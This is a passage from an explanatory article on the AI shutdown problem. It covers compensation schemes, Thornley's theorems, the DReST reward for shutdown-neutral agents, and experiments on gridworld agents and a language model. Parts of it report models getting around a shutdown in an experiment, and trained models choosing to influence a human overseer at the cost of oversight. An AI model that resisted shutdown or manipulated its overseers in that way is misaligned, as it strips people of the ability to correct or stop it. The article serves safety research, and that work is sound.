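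| 10 | 10 | Give up nothing either way |
| 11 | 10.47 | Give up as much as 0.47 to keep it working |

The payment acts as a terminal value, so any amount above 10 would also make the agent switch itself off immediately if it could.

It is easy to get the payment slightly wrong. If the designer calculates a payment of 10 using γ = 0.9 but the agent's discount factor is 0.91, staying on is worth 11.1 and the agent resists shutdown. If the agent finds a way to earn 2 per step, staying on is worth 20. Even a correct payment of 10 is worth only 9 if it arrives a step late. A fixed payment therefore can't keep the agent indifferent, and the correction has to follow the agent's current expectations exactly.

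Under total reward, an agent that stays on forever at r = 1 accumulates infinite reward, so no finite one-time reward for shutting down can make it indifferent. With a fixed deadline and T steps left, the one-time reward that makes it indifferent is T, which falls by 1 at every step.

Under long-run average reward, a one-off reward for shutdown has no effect, however large. An agent that receives a billion on shutdown still has a gain of 0 afterwards, so it prefers to keep running with a gain of 1. For the agent to be indifferent, the shutdown state has to give a reward equal to the optimal gain, here 1, at every step forever. At 0.999 per step, the agent would give up any finite one-off reward to avoid shutdown, and at 1.001 it would give up any such reward to bring shutdown about. An agent that ranks policies by gain and then by bias is also sensitive to one-off errors. If the reward of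 1 per step starts a step late, it would give up as much as 1 to avoid shutdown.

### Which expectation to pay

A designer who compensates an agent for being shut down has to decide when to calculate the reward the agent would otherwise have expected. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, first considers calculating it once the agent has reached a state where people can shut it down. The agent is then indifferent between carrying on and shutting down in that state, but it may not be indifferent about getting there. In Carey's numerical example, reaching the button is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it. The agent therefore goes to the button if avoiding it would yield 0.01 less, and avoids the button if that would yield 0.01 more, perhaps because the agent can use the button's parts for something else.

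Carey tests this in a small game between a person and an AI system. The system's reward function has a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A faulty system causes a loss of 50 in half of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2. The person can achieve a positive expected result by ordering shutdown at the right moment if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off, but no instructions can achieve one if avoiding it leaves the system slightly better off.

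The alternative is to give the agent a reward equal to what it would have expected from avoiding shutdown altogether, including by bypassing the button. That makes the agent exactly indifferent, which has the drawback noted earlier that its choice is undefined. One could tell it to defer to people whenever it is indifferent. But Carey points out that it would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would need instructions in all those situations, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unsolved. He also considers giving a very large reward for shutdown, but then the system shuts down whether its reward function is right or wrong, and does no good in either case.

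An exactly indifferent agent also has no reason to preserve the arrangement. Armstrong notes that it would be willing to delete itself and hand control to a program that pursues the original reward without the correction. To prevent this, he reduces the amount subtracted for the new reward function by a small fraction ε, so that the agent cares slightly about how well things go after the switch. Among otherwise equally good plans, it then prefers those that preserve its later behaviour. But any fixed ε above zero distorts the agent's earlier behaviour for some reward functions. With ε = 0.01, for example, an action worth 1 under the new function counts as 0.01, so the agent would choose it over one worth 0.005 under the old.

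For shutdown, ε has no effect if the new function is zero everywhere, because it multiplies zero. But if the new function pays 1 per step for being off, that reward is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the correction is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so shutdown is worth 10.1 and staying on is worth 10. If the agent can influence whether shutdown happens, the term that protects the arrangement therefore gives it a small reason to cause shutdown, and it is no longer indifferent.

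Armstrong describes another method that avoids compensation. Suppose two random physical events that nobody can influence each have a tiny probability of occurring, and one presses the button while the other blocks it. The agent receives reward only if one of these events occurs, for shutting down if the button was pressed and for working if it was blocked. When the agent sees that the button has been pressed, it knows that no event blocked it, so only the reward for shutting down can still matter. It has no reason to influence the people who control the button, because their decision doesn't affect the rare cases in which it can earn reward. Armstrong sees a slight flaw in that, if people are about to press the button and the two events are equally likely, the agent devotes half its efforts to preparing for the unlikely case where the button is blocked.

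### Why ordinary preferences lead to resistance or seeking

The difficulty with compensation is an instance of a more general result. Thornley proves three theorems about agents with preferences over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The first is that an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome and doesn't care about manipulating the button for its own sake.

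That theorem alone doesn't rule out an agent with no preference about the button. Under the second theorem, such indifference will be rare. The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of what other options are available. Completeness rules out the preferential gaps described earlier. Under these assumptions, any improvement to one of two tied trajectories breaks the tie.

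Thornley's example is an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. For a given length, it always prefers more facts. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, because the agent values every long trajectory differently. At most six pairs can therefore tie, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. In those cases, by the first theorem, it has a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

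By the third theorem, which concerns patience, the agent will sometimes give up reward to do so. An agent can escape these results only by violating at least one of their assumptions. Compensation violates the assumption that preferences don't depend on what else is available, because the compensation for shutdown changes with the reward the agent could have received by carrying on. Thornley sees some promise in this approach, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be shutdownable. He prefers to give up the completeness assumption.

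### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long. But it would have a preferential gap in all 36 mixed pairs, and adding a fact to one side of a pair wouldn't create a preference. A criterion that gives every plan a finite number can't produce such gaps.

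In this work, "preference" describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The trained agent should therefore choose at random between the available trajectory lengths, then do as well as it can within that length.

An agent that randomly resisted shutdown half the time would hardly be safe. In practice, however, an agent rarely chooses a trajectory length outright, and its actions usually only change the probabilities of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) relies on a proof by Thornley about how an agent with these preferences will, under further conditions, choose between two options that could lead to the same finite set of trajectory lengths. For each option, the agent adds up how well it would do at each length, without weighting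 by the probability of that length, and it chooses the option with the higher sum.

In the earlier example, protecting the button cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 20%. Suppose leaving it alone gives the agent a value of 3 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and protecting it lowers that value by 1 either way. An agent that maximises expected value gets 6.5 from leaving the button alone and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6 from protecting it, so it protects the button. The neutral agent compares 3 + 10 = 13 with 2 + 9 = 11 and leaves the button alone. It would do the same even if protecting the button cut the chance of shutdown to one in a million. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

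Thornley and colleagues argue informally that if an agent chooses at random between shorter and longer times before shutdown when the choice requires no sacrifice, it also won't make sacrifices to change the probabilities of those times. Doing so would be like deciding by coin flip and then paying to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour, but call their arguments somewhat speculative.

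### The DReST reward function

To train these preferences, Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same task many times. They call each run a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode. The agent can't remember its earlier runs or tell which run it is in. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total coin value the agent could have collected at the chosen length. This reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, though its discount depends on how often the agent has chosen a length and not on how long it waits.

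If the agent had spread its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. The exponent is therefore positive for a length it has chosen more often than that, which lowers the reward, and negative for a length it has chosen less often, which raises the reward. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run first gets 0.95 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.05 times for switching to the short run.

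If the agent collects as much as it can in each of a series of 32 runs, it earns a total reward of about 15.9 by choosing the same length every time, and an expected 32.7 by choosing each length with probability 0.5. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, but would require the agent to remember its last choice. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of more than one run chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible given that length.

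Dividing by m resembles taking a lifetime average, but a lifetime average can still favour one run length over another. Suppose the agent can collect at most 2 in a run of four steps and at most 3 in a run of eight. The lifetime averages are 0.5 and 0.375, so an agent that maximises the lifetime average prefers the short run. If the long run offered 5 instead of 3, its average would be 0.625 and the agent would prefer it. Dividing by m gives the best run of either length a reward of 1, before the adjustment for earlier choices. However, the designer has to know or estimate the best possible result for each length, while a lifetime average divides by the number of steps, which is easy to count.

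The estimate can be fairly rough. In one test, Thornley and colleagues removed the division by m, gave a coin at one length a value of 1, and varied the value of a coin at another length from 0.01 to 100. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between the two lengths, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each half the time. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 means the agent chooses the less common length about 11% of the time. A tenfold error left the agent biased but still choosing both lengths, whereas a 1% error in the compensation scheme produces a strict preference.

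### Experiments with small agents and a language model

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in gridworlds with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best available coin is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins collected, for 131,072 runs each. The ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and collected the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They took about as long as the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins.

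Those agents stored a separate policy for each situation in a single gridworld, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, using PPO and A2C with five random seeds each, and tested them on 200 others based on layouts the agents hadn't seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 descriptions with higher coin values.

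In the table, usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the trajectory length it has chosen.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds but worse on the new ones, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training set too closely. The language model had the much simpler task of picking one of five listed options, such as pressing the button and taking the more valuable coin. One DReST model chose the best long run 436 times in 1,000 and the best short run 564 times, while the ordinary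 model chose the long run every time. The DReST model took significantly longer to reach maximum usefulness.

A further test examined behaviour closer to resisting shutdown. In 100 written scenarios, the language model could influence a human overseer, which brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The other option kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for any given trajectory length. The ordinary models chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST models 47%, but a neutral agent, as the theory describes it, should never do so. A rate of 47% is close to what one would expect if the model had learned to choose at random whenever a question involved more time. Cullen and colleagues still plan to test whether agents trained to randomise between fixed lengths also stop giving up reward to change the probabilities of different lengths.

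### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and a neutral agent ignores this. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If each coin is worth 1 and the agent has time for only one in the short run, the neutral agent collects 1.5 on average instead of 2. Both agents get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

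Thorstad compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be richer if you haven't paid, whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. This leaves out how not paying affects your chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run.

He adds that the loss can be arbitrarily large. If the long run offered 100, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average, while the ordinary agent would collect 100. The proportional loss is limited, though, because an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths and does as well as it can in each gets at least half of the best possible result. With ten lengths, it is guaranteed only a tenth.

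Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer runs, and a more advanced agent with that preference might resist shutdown. They also expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense outside gridworlds, where the length of a run is uncertain. Such an agent would work like an expected-value maximiser that takes the chance of shutdown as given. It would plan ahead, finish its jobs and prepare for both short and long runs.

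This answers the complaint about random choice, but the agent still won't work to extend its run, and in Thorstad's example that can make the loss larger. Suppose pressing the button makes a five-step run 99% likely, leaving it alone makes a two-step run 99% likely, and an agent that goes to the button first can't reach a coin within two steps. Pressing the button then gives 0 in a short run and 2 in a long one, while leaving it alone gives 1 in a short run and 2 in a long one. The neutral agent compares the unweighted sums, 2 and 3, so it never presses the button. It collects about 1.01 on average, while pressing the button would have averaged 1.98.

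The agent is safe to shut down because it doesn't work to prolong its run, so better training can't remove this loss of reward. But the operators can avoid much of it by giving the agent more time. If they extend the run to five steps, the neutral agent collects both coins. Some reward is still lost when the agent could tell that more time would help but the operators can't. The agent may not warn them, since it wouldn't give up any reward to get an extension.

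Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for dangerous resistance is weak. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. Thorstad also cites later work in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

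Clearer instructions help only if the agent is disposed to follow them. Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, but recognise that it would be a poor one if it were as hard to instil as the right goals. Thornley has suggested that neutrality should be easier to instil, because trainers can directly observe the length of a run and the rule is simple enough that agents may carry it over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well agents retain neutrality and other trained conditions outside the training environment.
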